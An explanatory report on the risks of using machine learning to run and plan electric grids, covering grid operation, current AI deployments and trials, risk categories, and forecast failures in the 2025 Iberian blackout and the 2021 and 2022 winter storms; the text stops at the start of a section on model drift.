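# Risks of using AI to run and plan electric grids

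## How is a power grid run, and where does machine learning come in?

An electric grid is the network of power plants, high-voltage lines, substations and local wires that brings electricity from generators to customers. The United States has about 642,000 miles of high-voltage line and 6.3 million miles of distribution line, according to Department of Energy (DOE) figures cited in R&D World's *As U.S. power demand surges, Brookhaven taps AWS*. The high-voltage network and the large power plants together form the bulk power system, which supplies the local distribution networks. A grid operator is the organisation that balances supply and demand and keeps the network within its physical limits. One such operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), manages about 1,250 generating units and 90% of the state's electric load, according to its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine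 Learning* (2025).

Grid operators, and the utilities that own the wires, used computers to forecast and calculate long before the present wave of artificial intelligence (AI). They are now giving, or considering giving, more of that work to machine learning, meaning programs that derive their behaviour from data instead of from rules that an engineer wrote. They hope to gain speed and accuracy. But such a program can be wrong in ways its users don't notice, and an attacker can deceive it or tamper with it. These failures are dangerous because the program's output may affect equipment such as a circuit breaker or a power plant. How serious the danger is depends on which part of running the grid the program is used for.

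### Balance, frequency and spare capacity

Power lines store almost no energy, so generators (and, increasingly, batteries) must supply at every moment what customers draw plus what the lines lose as heat. The grid's frequency shows whether they are supplying the right amount. Most electricity still comes from heavy rotating machines, and in North America these turn in step so that the current alternates 60 times a second, or 60 hertz (Hz). When customers draw more power than the turbines put in, the difference comes from the energy of the spinning rotors, which slow down, and the frequency falls across the whole network. When there is too much supply, the rotors speed up and the frequency rises.

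The initial rate of fall is roughly f × ΔP / 2E, where f is the normal frequency, ΔP the missing power and E the kinetic energy in all the rotors together. If a grid with 300 gigawatt-seconds of rotor energy suddenly loses a 2-gigawatt plant (round numbers, for illustration), the frequency starts to fall at 60 × 2 / 600, or 0.2 Hz per second. At that rate, it would drop by 0.2 Hz within a second. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), a study from Idaho National Laboratory, gives 59.8 to 60.2 Hz as a typical range and counts a drop of 0.2 Hz as a major event. If the fall continues, automatic devices cut off blocks of customers to keep the rest of the grid running, and power plants may disconnect to protect their machinery, which makes the shortage worse.

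Power plants, lines and transformers sometimes fail without warning. Grid operators therefore run the network so that it could lose any single large component and still stay within its limits, a rule called N-1. To meet it, they hold operating reserve, which is generation or flexible demand kept ready to cover forecast errors and sudden losses. They also leave spare capacity on the lines. If two identical lines run side by side and each can carry 1,000 megawatts, operators have to limit the pair to a total of about 1,000, because if one line failed, the other would have to carry the whole flow.

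This spare capacity costs money, so there is always a reason to want better forecasts and faster calculations. It also lets the grid tolerate some mistakes. A poor forecast or bad advice from an AI system does no physical harm until it uses up the spare capacity.

### One day of operation

The times that follow are typical of North American practice, and each grid operator sets its own.

The day before, the grid operator forecasts hourly demand, along with wind and solar output. Demand minus wind and solar output is the load that other plants must serve. A large steam plant can need many hours to start, so the operator has to choose in advance which plants will run, a decision called unit commitment. Each plant can be on or off in each hour, which gives far too many possible schedules to check one by one. Optimisation software therefore searches for one that covers the forecast and the reserve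 at close to the lowest cost. Mistakes are hard to correct on the day, because a steam plant that wasn't started in the morning won't be ready for the evening peak. The operator then has to rely on batteries, fast gas turbines, imports or customers willing to cut their use.

On the day itself, dispatch software sets the output of the running plants, commonly every five minutes. The underlying calculation, called optimal power flow, finds the plant outputs that minimise the total cost Σᵢ cᵢ(Pᵢ), where cᵢ(Pᵢ) is the cost of running plant i at output Pᵢ. Power in must equal power out at every point of the network, each plant must stay within its range, and no line may exceed its rating. A stricter version requires these limits to hold even after the loss of any one component. This takes a lot of computation, and ERCOT writes that its own version is slow enough to restrict how many studies it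 can do in real time. Between dispatch runs, a simpler automatic program sends small corrections to selected plants every few seconds.

Good dispatch depends on an accurate picture of the network. SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) collects readings from field equipment and sends commands back. Stewart and colleagues cite one SCADA sample every four seconds as a usual rate, against 30 samples a second from phasor measurement units, which are newer and more precise sensors. Some readings are always missing or wrong, so state estimation computes the most likely voltages and flows across the whole network, usually every few minutes. The standard method looks for the state x that minimises the sum of [(zᵢ − hᵢ(x)) / σᵢ]², where zᵢ is a meter's reading, hᵢ(x) is the reading expected if x were the true state, and σᵢ is the meter's expected error. Accurate meters therefore count for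 more than poor ones, and a reading that fits badly with all the others can be identified as probably faulty.

Contingency analysis uses the estimated state to simulate the loss of one component at a time, often covering hundreds or thousands of components, and lists the losses that would overload other equipment. It also runs every few minutes. Control-room operators review the list and can change the dispatch or switch lines before anything goes wrong.

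Protection is the last and fastest layer. When a tree touches a line, a relay detects the surge of current within one or two cycles (a cycle lasts a sixtieth of a second), and a breaker opens a few cycles later. The whole sequence takes around a tenth of a second, which is too fast for a person to take part.

Engineers distinguish operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment, from information technology (IT), the office systems for tasks such as email and billing. A fault in a billing program can lose money or expose private data, while a fault in OT can open or close a circuit breaker. OT and IT are becoming less separate, partly because utilities are beginning to use cloud computing in OT.

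A relay works on a timescale nearly a million times shorter than the day-ahead forecast's. An engineer has hours to review tomorrow's forecast and minutes to consider a contingency list, but nobody can review a relay's action before it takes effect.

### Kinds of machine learning

Supervised learning trains a model on examples with known answers. For a demand forecast, these might be several years of hourly records, each pairing the temperature, hour and day of the week with the demand that followed. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions come close to the recorded demand. The model can then predict tomorrow's demand from tomorrow's weather. Researchers were already investigating neural networks for this task in 1990, according to *Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Technology in Power System Applications* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2024).

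In reinforcement learning, a program learns without being given the correct answers. It tries actions, receives a reward or a penalty after each, and shifts towards the actions that bring more reward. This suits decisions about when to charge and discharge a grid battery, because the value of each decision depends on later ones. Trial and error on a live grid would be reckless, so researchers train these programs in simulators. Stewart and colleagues point out that this requires good grid models, which are in short supply.

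A language model learns from enormous amounts of text to predict which words come next. This lets it answer questions, summarise documents and pass requests to other software. In grid work, it can extract the relevant equipment and dates from free-form outage reports. ERCOT sees promise in such models as supporting tools but also lists weaknesses, including scarce training data on power systems and a lack of grounding in physics.

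An important use of supervised learning for the grid is training a neural network to reproduce the answers of conventional network software, which engineers can run on many thousands of cases to produce the training data. A conventional solver repeatedly corrects its estimate, while the trained neural network performs one fixed series of arithmetic steps and is therefore much faster. Its answer is approximate, and the method doesn't guarantee that the answer obeys the laws of physics. Laboratories call large, general versions of these neural networks grid foundation models.

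### What the models do, and on whose authority

Stewart and colleagues sort the uses of machine learning by function into detection, prediction, and optimisation and control. They put business uses such as customer chatbots in a separate category, which includes most generative AI at utilities. Detection means noticing a fault, a failing transformer or an intruder in the data stream. This is hard because a model has to tell real disturbances from bad readings. A dip in a single sensor is probably a bad reading, while a dip in voltage and frequency across the system is probably a real disturbance. Prediction covers demand, wind and solar output, equipment failures and outages. Optimisation and control means choosing settings, such as the voltage on a feeder or the order in which crews restore lines after a storm.

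AI systems can be sorted by how much authority they have over the grid. Some only advise, and a person reads the result and decides. Others propose a specific action and carry it out once someone approves, which is known as having a human in the loop. A third group acts alone. The usual advice is to match human oversight to the consequences of a mistake, so that a program may send outage texts to customers by itself but may not open a transmission breaker.

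Two things complicate this scale. First, relays have always acted alone on the grid, using fixed settings that an engineer chose and tested, but letting a *learned* model act alone would be new. Second, advice can have more influence than its label suggests. A demand forecast doesn't open breakers, but if it goes directly into the unit commitment software, it helps determine which plants start, whether or not anyone has checked it closely.

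### What is running, what is on trial and what is still research

Forecasting is the most established use. In August 2025 ERCOT described two machine learning tools that it already uses. One predicts how much charge remains in the grid's batteries, which matters because an empty battery can't serve as a reserve. The other predicts the consumption of large flexible loads, which are big customers that can change their demand quickly. Both forecast two hours ahead in five-minute steps, and a day and a week ahead in hourly steps, with an update every hour. The software averages forecasts from seven supervised models, and a neural network suited to time series provides an additional forecast for some extreme weather. Staff use the tools to find and analyse problems in the market, so their role on the scale of authority is advisory.

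A third ERCOT tool, which looks for anomalies in market prices, is best described as still in development. ERCOT first lists it among the techniques it has deployed, but then writes that it "is developing" the tool and that a rule-based program does the job for now. The tool is meant to catch pricing anomalies that mostly came from bad input data to the dispatch software, a problem that arises even without AI. Some of these anomalies could go undetected for more than six months.

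The best-known American case of AI in distribution is a programme at Entergy Louisiana. Smart meters record the electricity supply at each home, and a model uses those records to predict which neighbourhood transformers are close to failure, so that crews can work on them first. In *We're taking steps to advance reliability across our region* (July 2024), the company claims that it prevented 536 unplanned outages and more than 48,000 outage minutes in one year. These figures are hard to check even in principle, because once a crew has replaced a transformer, no one can observe whether it would have failed. The count of prevented outages therefore assumes that the model was right about each one.

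Sources also disagree about what the Entergy system does. Stewart and colleagues present it as a successful case of closed-loop optimisation that reroutes power automatically, but Entergy mentions only prediction followed by planned maintenance. The company does have equipment that reroutes power around a damaged line, often within seconds. Hooks (2026), in *Self-Healing Networks Improve Reliability for More Than 500,000 Customers*, traces that programme back to early 2020 and does not describe it as AI. Stewart and colleagues probably merged the two. The difference matters because Entergy describes a learned model that advises a maintenance team, not one that acts alone on a real network.

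Most of the trials are in grid planning. Before a new power plant or data centre can connect, engineers must study what it would do to the network, and the queues for these studies are long. At the Southwest Power Pool, the grid operator for part of the central United States, they take 18 to 27 months. Stewart and colleagues report that the operator hopes to cut this by up to 80% with an AI tool, with the first pilots due in the winter of 2025–26. The grid operator PJM and the utility Duke Energy use AI for parts of the same process, according to Canary Media's *These AI tools could help get clean power onto the grid faster*. *Machine Learning Curves* (Walton, December 2026) reported that ERCOT is working on it with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

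Southern California Edison has tried a system from ThinkLabs AI. The utility's engineers spend about six hours on each customer's connection request, and because of a backlog each request takes 30 to 35 days. The trial system processed a year of hourly power flows for more than 100 circuits in under three minutes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *ThinkLabs AI Teams with Southern California Edison to Explore AI-Powered Solutions* (2026). The article reads like company copy and gives no error rates, so the speed is a vendor's claim and the accuracy is unknown.

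Planning is a sensible place to start using machine learning because engineers have days or weeks to check a result and can run the conventional study alongside it. Trials closer to the control room are fewer and more cautious. The California Independent System Operator is piloting an assistant that sifts outage reports for its staff. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory is testing tools from Amazon Web Services in its own operations centre, away from any live grid, and AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads* quotes a researcher there on wanting to "augment human oversight".

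The largest claimed speedups come from the national laboratories. In November 2026, Duane Verner of Argonne National Laboratory said an AI model built with other national laboratories had done grid computations 4,000 times faster than most utilities can, according to MeriTalk (2026), a news outlet for government technology. The remark concerned demonstration projects and didn't include the model's name, the calculation it performed or any measure of error, so the speedup can't be compared with any other.

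Brookhaven National Laboratory has been more specific about GENCO, a single neural network for three tasks. Its paper *From Vision to Reality* reports that GENCO computes power flows up to 30 times faster than a standard solver, and optimal power flow up to 85 times faster with costs within 0.3% of the best solution. These figures are also self-reported, but they can be checked. GENCO's power flow errors are comparable to those of the simplified linear method that engineers already use when they need a quick answer, so part of the speed is available without AI. In state estimation, GENCO always returns an answer, even where classical methods fail to converge. This is useful when the measurements are merely sparse, but it can hide a problem when the failure to converge was a sign of an error in the data or the network model.

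Other projects are at a similar stage. Microsoft Research has released a small model that predicts optimal power flow in milliseconds, and Argonne National Laboratory's *GridMind* presents a set of AI agents (systems built on a language model that plan steps and act through software tools) for control-room analysis. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Brookhaven Lab to Lead $14M AI Project for Nation's Electric Grid* describes a DOE award of about $14 million that the lab won in September 2026. The project aims to take grid foundation models "From Proof of Concept to Real-world Impacts", according to its title, and "proof of concept" is a fair description of their current stage.

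Analysts in 2024 thought AI was unlikely to control the grid autonomously any time soon, and so far they have been right, at least about the bulk power system. In autumn, *AI for Transmission Operations and Planning* (Tuohy, 2025) summed up the field for the Electric Power Research Institute as good ideas with a "generally low level of maturity and adoption". Newer funding has gone mainly into tools that inform people. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) describes DOE funding for systems that speed up studies and support operators in real time. Stewart and colleagues list one commercial product, from Google's Tapestry project, under autonomous grid control, but the listing doesn't show that it has been deployed.

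The evidence is limited because it consists mostly of announcements, and a utility that let a model switch equipment on a local feeder would have no duty to publicise it. If learned models do start to act on their own, they are more likely to do so in the distribution network. For example, the meter maker Itron is adding AI processors to a platform that supports more than 13 million devices, and voltage control is one possible use.

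### Four categories of risk

On 29 April 2024 DOE (2024) released a summary report on AI in critical energy infrastructure, in which it sorted the risks into four categories:

- Unintentional failure, in which a model gives a wrong output although nobody has interfered with it. A demand forecast that learned from mild winters may come out far too low in a deep freeze, so that too few plants are running when the cold arrives.
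- Attacks on AI systems, in which someone manipulates a model or the data it depends on. False sensor readings could hide an overheating transformer from the program that is supposed to notice it.
- Attacks carried out with AI, in which the target may use no AI at all. An intruder could have a language model write convincing emails to a utility's engineers in order to steal their passwords for the SCADA system.
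- Compromise of the AI software supply chain, in which the damage is done before the product reaches the utility. A tampered component in a vendor's forecasting package could arrive at dozens of utilities with a routine update.

None of the four covers the electricity that AI consumes, which strains the grid but is not a failure of any model grid operators use.

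## How can a wrong output turn into a blackout?

Most wrong outputs never affect customers, because several safeguards can catch the error or limit its effects. Control-room operators may notice the mistake, and operating reserve can cover it. Protection systems isolate faulty or overloaded equipment, and automatic load shedding disconnects some customers to keep the rest supplied. A whole region loses power only when all of these safeguards fail to contain the problem, and in the worst blackouts the safeguards themselves help spread it.

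### From a bad forecast to an outage

Suppose a model forecasts tomorrow's evening peak 2 gigawatts (GW) too low, perhaps because its training data included no similar weather. Control-room operators have the first chance to catch the error. They can compare the forecast with a second one, or with demand on similar days, and order more plants to start. But they may not notice the error, which is only 4% on a grid that serves 50 GW, and they may not review the forecast if it feeds straight into unit commitment.

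If nobody catches the error, demand exceeds scheduled generation the next evening and the grid operator calls on its reserve, which is usually enough. But reserve that is covering a forecast error can't cover anything else. A grid operator that holds 3 GW and uses 2 GW to cover a bad forecast has 1 GW left if a large plant fails. Every customer still has power at this point, but the grid can no longer survive some of the failures it is supposed to survive.

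This barrier is already weakening in North America. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the continent's grid reliability standards, found that conventional plants' forced outage rate, which measures how often breakdowns make them unavailable, rose to 9.2% in 2025 from a historical 7–8%. According to the American Public Power Association, NERC says this is shrinking deployable reserves.

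When reserve runs out, control-room operators can order utilities to disconnect groups of customers in turn. In these rotating outages, the operators choose who loses power and for how long. If the frequency falls too fast for that, automatic load shedding starts at preset frequencies. Spain's 50 Hz system, for example, first disconnects pumped-storage plants that are using power to pump water uphill, at 49.5 and 49.3 Hz. It then disconnects ordinary customers in six steps between 49.0 and 48.0 Hz.

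Protection can work against the other barriers, since each generator that a relay disconnects to prevent damage deepens the shortage.

A program with enough authority can act without operator review. Some utilities deliberately cut power to lines that could start wildfires in high wind, and Stewart and colleagues use this practice to illustrate the choices a grid AI system might face. A model that made this decision alone could black out a town on a safe day, even if no equipment had failed. It could also leave a dangerous line switched on, which wouldn't cause an outage but might start a fire.

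### Two errors of the same size

The formula for the initial fall in frequency, f × ΔP / 2E, shows how much speed matters. Take a 60 Hz grid that serves 50 GW and has 200 gigawatt-seconds of kinetic energy in its rotors. A control program wrongly opens the breakers of a 2 GW power station. The frequency starts to fall at

60 × 2 / (2 × 200) = 0.3 Hz per second.

This example assumes that automatic load shedding begins 0.7 Hz below normal, though the setting differs from grid to grid. If nothing responded, a frequency falling at 0.3 Hz per second would reach that level in about 2.3 seconds.

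On a real grid, other generators automatically raise their output as the frequency drops, and batteries can do so very quickly. European rules require this response to start within 2 seconds but allow up to 30 seconds for the full response, according to FAU (2025), a note from the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg. So 2.3 seconds is a worst case. Even so, no control-room operator could do anything useful in the time available.

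The forecast that was 4% too low also leaves a shortfall of 2 GW, but this one builds up over an hour, at about 33 megawatts (MW) a minute. It grows by less than 170 MW between five-minute dispatch runs. Even if nothing on the grid responded, the frequency would take more than two minutes to fall by 0.7 Hz, because the shortfall starts from zero. (A shortfall that grows at a steady rate r lowers the frequency by f × r × t² / 4E after time t.) In practice, the automatic program that corrects plant output every few seconds would cover the first few megawatts, dispatch would cover more, and staff would have most of an hour to start fast gas turbines or buy imports.

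The danger of an error depends on its size, how quickly it takes effect, and what the program that made it can do without human approval. A forecast that is wrong by 2 GW can raise the cost of supplying power that evening, while a controller that wrongly disconnects 2 GW by itself can cause an emergency before anyone knows it has acted.

Sudden changes on this scale already happen without any AI error. The American Public Power Association's summary mentions two occasions in 2025 when data centres cut their own consumption by more than 1,000 MW. On the example grid, losing 1,000 MW of demand at once would initially raise the frequency by 0.15 Hz per second.

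### How a cascade gets past the barriers

A cascading failure is a chain of disconnections in which each one makes the next more likely. In the best-known kind, a line fails and its power shifts to neighbouring lines, which overload until their relays disconnect them too. This can happen even when every relay works correctly. The N-1 rule requires the grid to survive the first loss, but not a second or third that comes before operators have had time to adjust.

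On 28 April 2025, a blackout cut off all load in mainland Spain and Portugal, 25,638 MW in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal, according to the trade publication Digital Substation. The official account comes from a 49-member expert panel set up by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission system operators. The panel's media briefing, *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), calls it the most severe blackout on the European system in over 20 years and the first that resulted from overvoltage.

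Unlike frequency, voltage varies from place to place. Grid operators control it through reactive power, the part of an alternating current's power that flows back and forth between equipment without delivering net energy. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, and equipment that supplies it raises the voltage. A lightly loaded high-voltage line supplies reactive power, so voltage tends to rise when lines carry less power.

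Shortly after noon that day, power flows and voltages began to swing across the Iberian grid. Control-room operators followed the agreed procedure, which included connecting more lines and reducing exports to France. These steps damped the swings but also left lines more lightly loaded, and the voltage rose, though still within the permitted range. According to the Spanish government's report of June 2025, the grid was also short of plants able to control voltage. One scheduled plant had dropped out the evening before, and the grid operator had not replaced it. After the swings, the operator called up another plant, but it needed an hour and a half to start.

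At 12:32:57, 355 MW of generation disconnected in Granada. Another 727 MW disconnected in Badajoz 19 seconds later, and 928 MW more across five provinces one second after that, for a total of about 2 GW in 20 seconds. The main problem was rising voltage rather than the lost power, because Spain was still connected to the rest of Europe. Generators that disconnected had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose at the remaining plants, and their relays disconnected them too. ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* (2026) reports that Klaus Kaschnitz, who co-led the panel, put the "point of no return" at 12:33:18. The last generator stopped less than 12 seconds later.

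The barriers failed in different ways:

- Security studies had found the grid able to withstand any single loss that morning, Digital Substation reports. What came was a chain of losses.
- Control-room operators had reactors, which are coils that absorb reactive power, but had to switch them by hand. About 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was connected at 12:32, and there was no time to connect the rest. The grid operator's operations director said of an interval of a second and a half that it "is nothing for any human intervention", according to Ara's *Red Eléctrica rules out cyberattack and explains how the grid collapsed*.
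- Many wind and solar plants kept reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output and did not react to the voltage. Some conventional plants absorbed less than the rules required.
- Protection settings made matters worse. Digital Substation counts at least ten disconnections that broke the applicable requirements, and some relays acted instantly on voltages measured away from the point where the plant joined the grid.
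- Automatic load shedding worked as designed, but its designers had a shortage of power in mind. The frequency passed all six customer steps in about 1.4 seconds. Disconnecting customers also left the lines even more lightly loaded, and the Spanish government's report says this may have added to the overvoltage.

AI had no known part in the blackout. Neither ENTSO-E's diagram of root causes nor the Spanish government's conclusions include an AI system, and the government's conclusions also report no sign of a cyberattack at the companies examined. ECO News reports that the panel couldn't learn why some generators disconnected before the collapse because fault records were missing, but this gives no reason to suspect AI.

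The case is still relevant to AI risk because a cascade depends on the state of the grid, not on what started it. If a faulty controller had disconnected the same plants at the same moment, the voltage would have risen in the same way. The missing voltage-control plant also illustrates a risk of scheduling tools. If software picks the wrong plants the day before, the mistake may go unnoticed until it is too late to start another plant.

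### What else stops when the power does

Water utilities need electricity for pumps and treatment, and tall buildings often need it to lift water to the upper floors. Hospitals have backup generators, but these can fail or run out of fuel. Mobile phone masts commonly have batteries that last only for hours. Longer outages therefore do more harm, and the harm rises sharply when many backups run out at around the same time.

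The Iberian outage cut telecommunications and halted transport, according to The Sun Malaysia's *Spain says no cyberattack on grid operator during blackout*. Health care seems to have been less affected. The prime minister said the next day that hospitals, health centres and pharmacies were working without problems, according to a transcript published by the Spanish government (2025), although this is a government's account of its own response.

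The loss of communications also slowed the restoration of the grid. Several distribution companies could not operate substations remotely even after voltage returned, so they had to send crews. Control centres had trouble reaching those crews and, in some cases, each other. Several plants that were supposed to start without outside power failed to run stably until they received it. Restoration took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. The panel has since advised that telecommunications should keep working for at least 24 hours in a widespread outage.

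Outages also kill people, though few of the deaths are obvious at the time. *Lights Out* (Anderson and Bell, 2012) compared deaths in New York City during the August 2003 blackout, which affected much of the north-eastern United States and Ontario, with the number expected for that time of year. It estimated about 90 excess deaths, from illness as well as accidents.

### Which uses of AI could do the most damage

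Stewart and colleagues, whose Idaho National Laboratory study appeared in September 2025, offer a method for ranking uses of AI by the harm they could do. It starts with three properties of the AI system:

- *Availability* is the share of time that the system is working and able to process data. A utility that loses its fault location tool can probably find faults by hand. If it loses the system that manages outages, customers may wait much longer for power.
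- *Accuracy* is how often the output is right, including when the grid is under stress or the data are poor. An error in locating a fault on an underground cable can send a crew to dig in the wrong place.
- *Delay* is the whole time from measurement to usable output. Planning studies can tolerate a long delay, but a tool that detects a falling power line before it starts a fire cannot.

Even a correct output can be useless if it arrives too late. Stewart and colleagues describe a battery that should respond within one second but whose data takes five seconds to arrive. In the 2 GW example, load shedding would have begun before the battery's instruction arrived.

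The study then uses nine criteria to judge what would happen if each use of AI went wrong. Some concern the grid directly: how many customers lose power and for how long, whether anyone could be hurt, whether equipment needs replacing or can no longer be trusted, and how standard reliability statistics change. Others cover privacy, loss of critical data, cost and the utility's reputation. The last is whether people can still reason about what the system is doing.

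The types of failure come from a list of ten machine learning vulnerabilities by OWASP, a software security organisation. False vibration readings could lead a maintenance model to overlook a failing machine, and false frequency readings could lead an autonomous controller to split the grid in two when nothing was wrong. The list consists mainly of attacks, so the ranking is less informative about ordinary mistakes, although several of the consequences would be the same.

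In the study's worked examples, predictive maintenance has the lowest risk and autonomous grid control the highest. That order is consistent with how quickly each system acts and how much authority it has. People usually have days or weeks to challenge a maintenance model's output, but no time to challenge the decisions of a controller that acts in real time.

The ranking, colour-coded from green to red, is qualitative expert judgement and isn't based on probabilities, outage records or simulations. Stewart and colleagues warn that a use rated "moderate" at one utility may be "high" at another. The ranking helps a utility decide which uses to examine most closely, but it can't show that one use is twice as dangerous as another, or how likely either is to fail.

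### The risk of doing without AI

Stewart and colleagues also argue that refusing AI is not a safe default. People are slower than software, they make more mistakes when overloaded, and the grid is becoming harder to understand as it gains more devices and less predictable customers. The study rates the consequences of going without AI by the same criteria:

| Use | Consequence if the AI goes wrong | Consequence of doing without AI |
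|---|---|---|
| Predictive maintenance | Lowest | Low |
| Fault detection and location | Moderate to high | High |
| Autonomous grid control | Highest | Moderate |

It also rates the lack of AI in outage management as moderate, because repairs would take longer and cost more.

Based on the two columns, the case for AI is strongest in fault detection, since going without it could mean larger outages and slower discovery of dangerous conditions such as fallen lines. The case is weakest in autonomous control, where a failure would do the most harm and waiting would do only moderate harm. These comparisons rest on coarse labels, some of which are debatable. For example, the study rates the consequence of lacking predictive maintenance as low, even though it says this could lead to catastrophic equipment failures.

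A larger weakness is that the argument compares AI with purely manual work, although utilities already have relays, conventional optimisation software and rule-based alarms. The benefit of AI is whatever it adds to these, which may be much less than its advantage over an unaided operator.

The Iberian blackout illustrates both the argument and this weakness. heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* lists a lack of automation among the reasons the trouble escalated. People had to switch reactors by hand, and automating that task would clearly have helped. But an ordinary relay with a fixed rule can switch a reactor when the voltage passes a set limit. ENTSO-E (2026) describes the panel's solutions as "already technologically deployable", and the briefing's recommendations on voltage control, protection settings and restoration do not call for machine learning.

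## Why do grid models fail when nobody attacks them?

A machine learning model can make serious errors when grid conditions differ from those in its training data, a difference engineers call distribution shift. This difference can exist from the start if the training data were faulty or incomplete. It can also appear suddenly in a storm or grow over years as customers change how they use electricity. Even a model with perfect data can fail if its training rewarded the wrong result.

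Any forecast based on past records has these problems, so utilities had them long before machine learning. The best-documented failures are in demand forecasts by operators that haven't said what type of model they used. These failures are good evidence of how hard the conditions were to forecast, but weaker evidence of how machine learning models behave.

### Faulty and unrepresentative data

In December 2022, as Winter Storm Elliott moved into Texas, ERCOT's own models produced demand forecasts that were obviously too low. ERCOT (2023) traced most of the problem to a software update. Demand normally falls around Christmas, and the new version applied that holiday reduction twice. If a holiday lowers demand by 5% (a figure chosen for illustration), applying the reduction twice lowers the forecast by almost 10%. On a day that would need 70,000 MW without the holiday, the forecast would be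 about 3,300 MW too low.

ERCOT switched to two less sophisticated backup models from outside vendors, whose forecasts were also too low, though by less. The cold front reached the major cities several hours earlier than the weather forecasts predicted, and the temperature fell further. The forecast for the morning peak on 25 December was 21% too low five days ahead and still 4% too low one day ahead. The day-ahead error for 24 December was only 1.5%.

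Nobody lost power because of this. The reserves that ERCOT watches most closely never fell below 4,052 MW, well above the 2,300 MW at which it declares an emergency. ERCOT does not state whether its models used machine learning, but the mistake was in how the software handled the calendar, so it would have affected models with or without machine learning. The backups were also less independent than they looked, because a second model can't correct a bad weather forecast if it relies on similar weather data.

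Such a mistake can be harder to find in a learned model, which may combine hundreds of inputs in ways no engineer chose. ERCOT describes methods that estimate how much each input contributed to a prediction. One of them, SHAP, uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players. If someone had checked, SHAP might have shown that the holiday was lowering the forecast too much.

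Accurate records can also mislead. During the February 2021 storm, ERCOT had utilities disconnect up to 20,000 MW of customers. The highest hourly demand was 69,812 MW, but ERCOT later estimated that it would have reached 76,819 MW if everyone had stayed connected. A model trained on the raw readings would learn that demand levels off in extreme cold, when the readings were actually low because customers had lost power. By ERCOT's system-wide measure of temperature, that storm was the only weather in 15 years colder than Elliott, so the only readings from colder weather are the misleading ones. Engineers can train on ERCOT's estimate instead, but that also comes from a model.

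Maintenance data have a similar gap. When a utility replaces a transformer early, as Entergy did, nobody learns whether it would have failed. If engineers record all such transformers as healthy, the next version of the model will underestimate the risk for the kind of transformer that the first version rated as high-risk. This is statistical bias, a consistent error in one direction, and more data of the same kind won't remove it.

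Small utilities face a further difficulty because they usually buy their tools. Stewart and colleagues point out that models need to be tuned for the place where they will be used, and that small utilities often lack the bargaining power to make a vendor adjust its product. A fault detector trained on urban underground cables may do poorly on long rural overhead lines, even if the vendor's test results are honest.

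### Weather outside the training data

A model extrapolates when it forecasts for conditions outside the range of its training data, and the result depends on the type of model. A decision tree groups past hours by criteria such as whether the temperature was below −5 °C, then forecasts the average demand in the matching group. A random forest averages the forecasts of many trees. In their standard form, neither can forecast demand higher than any in its training data, however cold it gets.

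In Texas, for example, record winter demand before Elliott was a little under 70,000 MW. During Elliott, the hourly peak reached 73,910 MW. Even with a perfect weather forecast, a tree that grouped very cold mornings only with other cold mornings would have predicted demand about 4,000 MW too low, or worse.

A linear model extends the same straight line to temperatures outside its data. If demand has risen by 1,000 MW for each degree the temperature fell, the model adds another 1,000 MW for the next degree. That can be too little, because many heat pumps switch to less efficient backup heaters in deep cold, or too much, because heaters that are already running constantly can't draw any more. Neural networks can learn these changes in slope where they have data. Outside that range, many of them also extrapolate in a roughly straight line, with a slope that depends on details of the training.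 ERCOT argues that machine learning can capture patterns that linear models miss. This is a good argument for ordinary days but a much weaker one for a record freeze, when there may be no examples to learn from.

FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021) gives forecast errors for one such freeze. The table shows how far forecasts of peak demand on 15 February 2021 were from estimated demand. FERC is the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees interstate electricity transmission in the United States. MISO South is the southern part of the area run by the Midcontinent Independent System Operator.

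| Forecast made on | ERCOT | MISO South |
|---|---|---|
| 10 February | −8.95% | −17.87% |
| 11 February | −4.60% | −15.16% |
| 12 February | −4.12% | −12.54% |
| 13 February | −0.36% | −5.68% |
| 14 February | −0.05% | −1.17% |

By the last day, the forecasts were very accurate. ERCOT's appears extremely accurate, but it was compared with ERCOT's own estimate of what demand would have been, because that demand couldn't be measured. Earlier forecasts had large errors, about 5,500 MW for MISO South five days ahead. These errors matter because plant owners need several days to arrange fuel or call off maintenance.

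FERC and NERC do not state whether machine learning produced any of these forecasts, but people certainly had a part in them. ERCOT usually used one model for a whole day but this time combined several, and staff at the Southwest Power Pool warned control-room operators that the pool's forecasts might be too low. The blackouts happened because cold and fuel shortages stopped power plants from running, not because of the demand forecasts. For more than two days, ERCOT was missing an average of 34,000 MW of generation.

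Demand forecasts were worse during Winter Storm Elliott in December 2022. Many grid operators aim for errors near or below 3%, but most of those at the centre of the storm significantly underestimated the peaks of 23 and 24 December, according to FERC and NERC's *Inquiry into Bulk-Power System Operations During December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott* (2023). The average error across all forecasts for the two days was just under 10%, according to *Winter Storm Elliott Report Highlights Reliability Impact*, a summary by MRO, one of NERC's regional partners. E&E News' *Why the U.S. needs a grid that's 'bigger than the weather'* reports that PJM's first forecast for 23 December, made days ahead, was 14% too low.

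Duke Energy Carolinas underestimated its demand by around 10%, according to the consultancy ScottMadden's *Winter Storm Elliott*. On the morning of 24 December it had to disconnect up to 1,000 MW of customer demand. The forecast was only part of the reason. Duke's own plants were also failing, and PJM had cut back the power it was sending to Duke. At the worst point, 90,500 MW of generation was unexpectedly out of service across the eastern United States. These figures don't show which companies used machine learning, so we can't tell from them whether learned models did better or worse than others.

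An average error can hide large errors on the days that matter most. PJM's error exceeded its 3% target on only one day between 1 and 23 December. If a forecast is off by 1.5% on 22 days and by 10% on one, the average error is 1.9%, which is within the 3% target. One expert quoted by S&P Global called the average "wholly inappropriate" as a test, because the size of the misses is what matters. A utility that buys a forecasting model should ask for its errors on the coldest and hottest days and the number of such days the vendor tested.

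### A grid that keeps changing

A model can also become wrong through drift, a gradual or sudden change in the relationship it learned, even while its inputs look normal.

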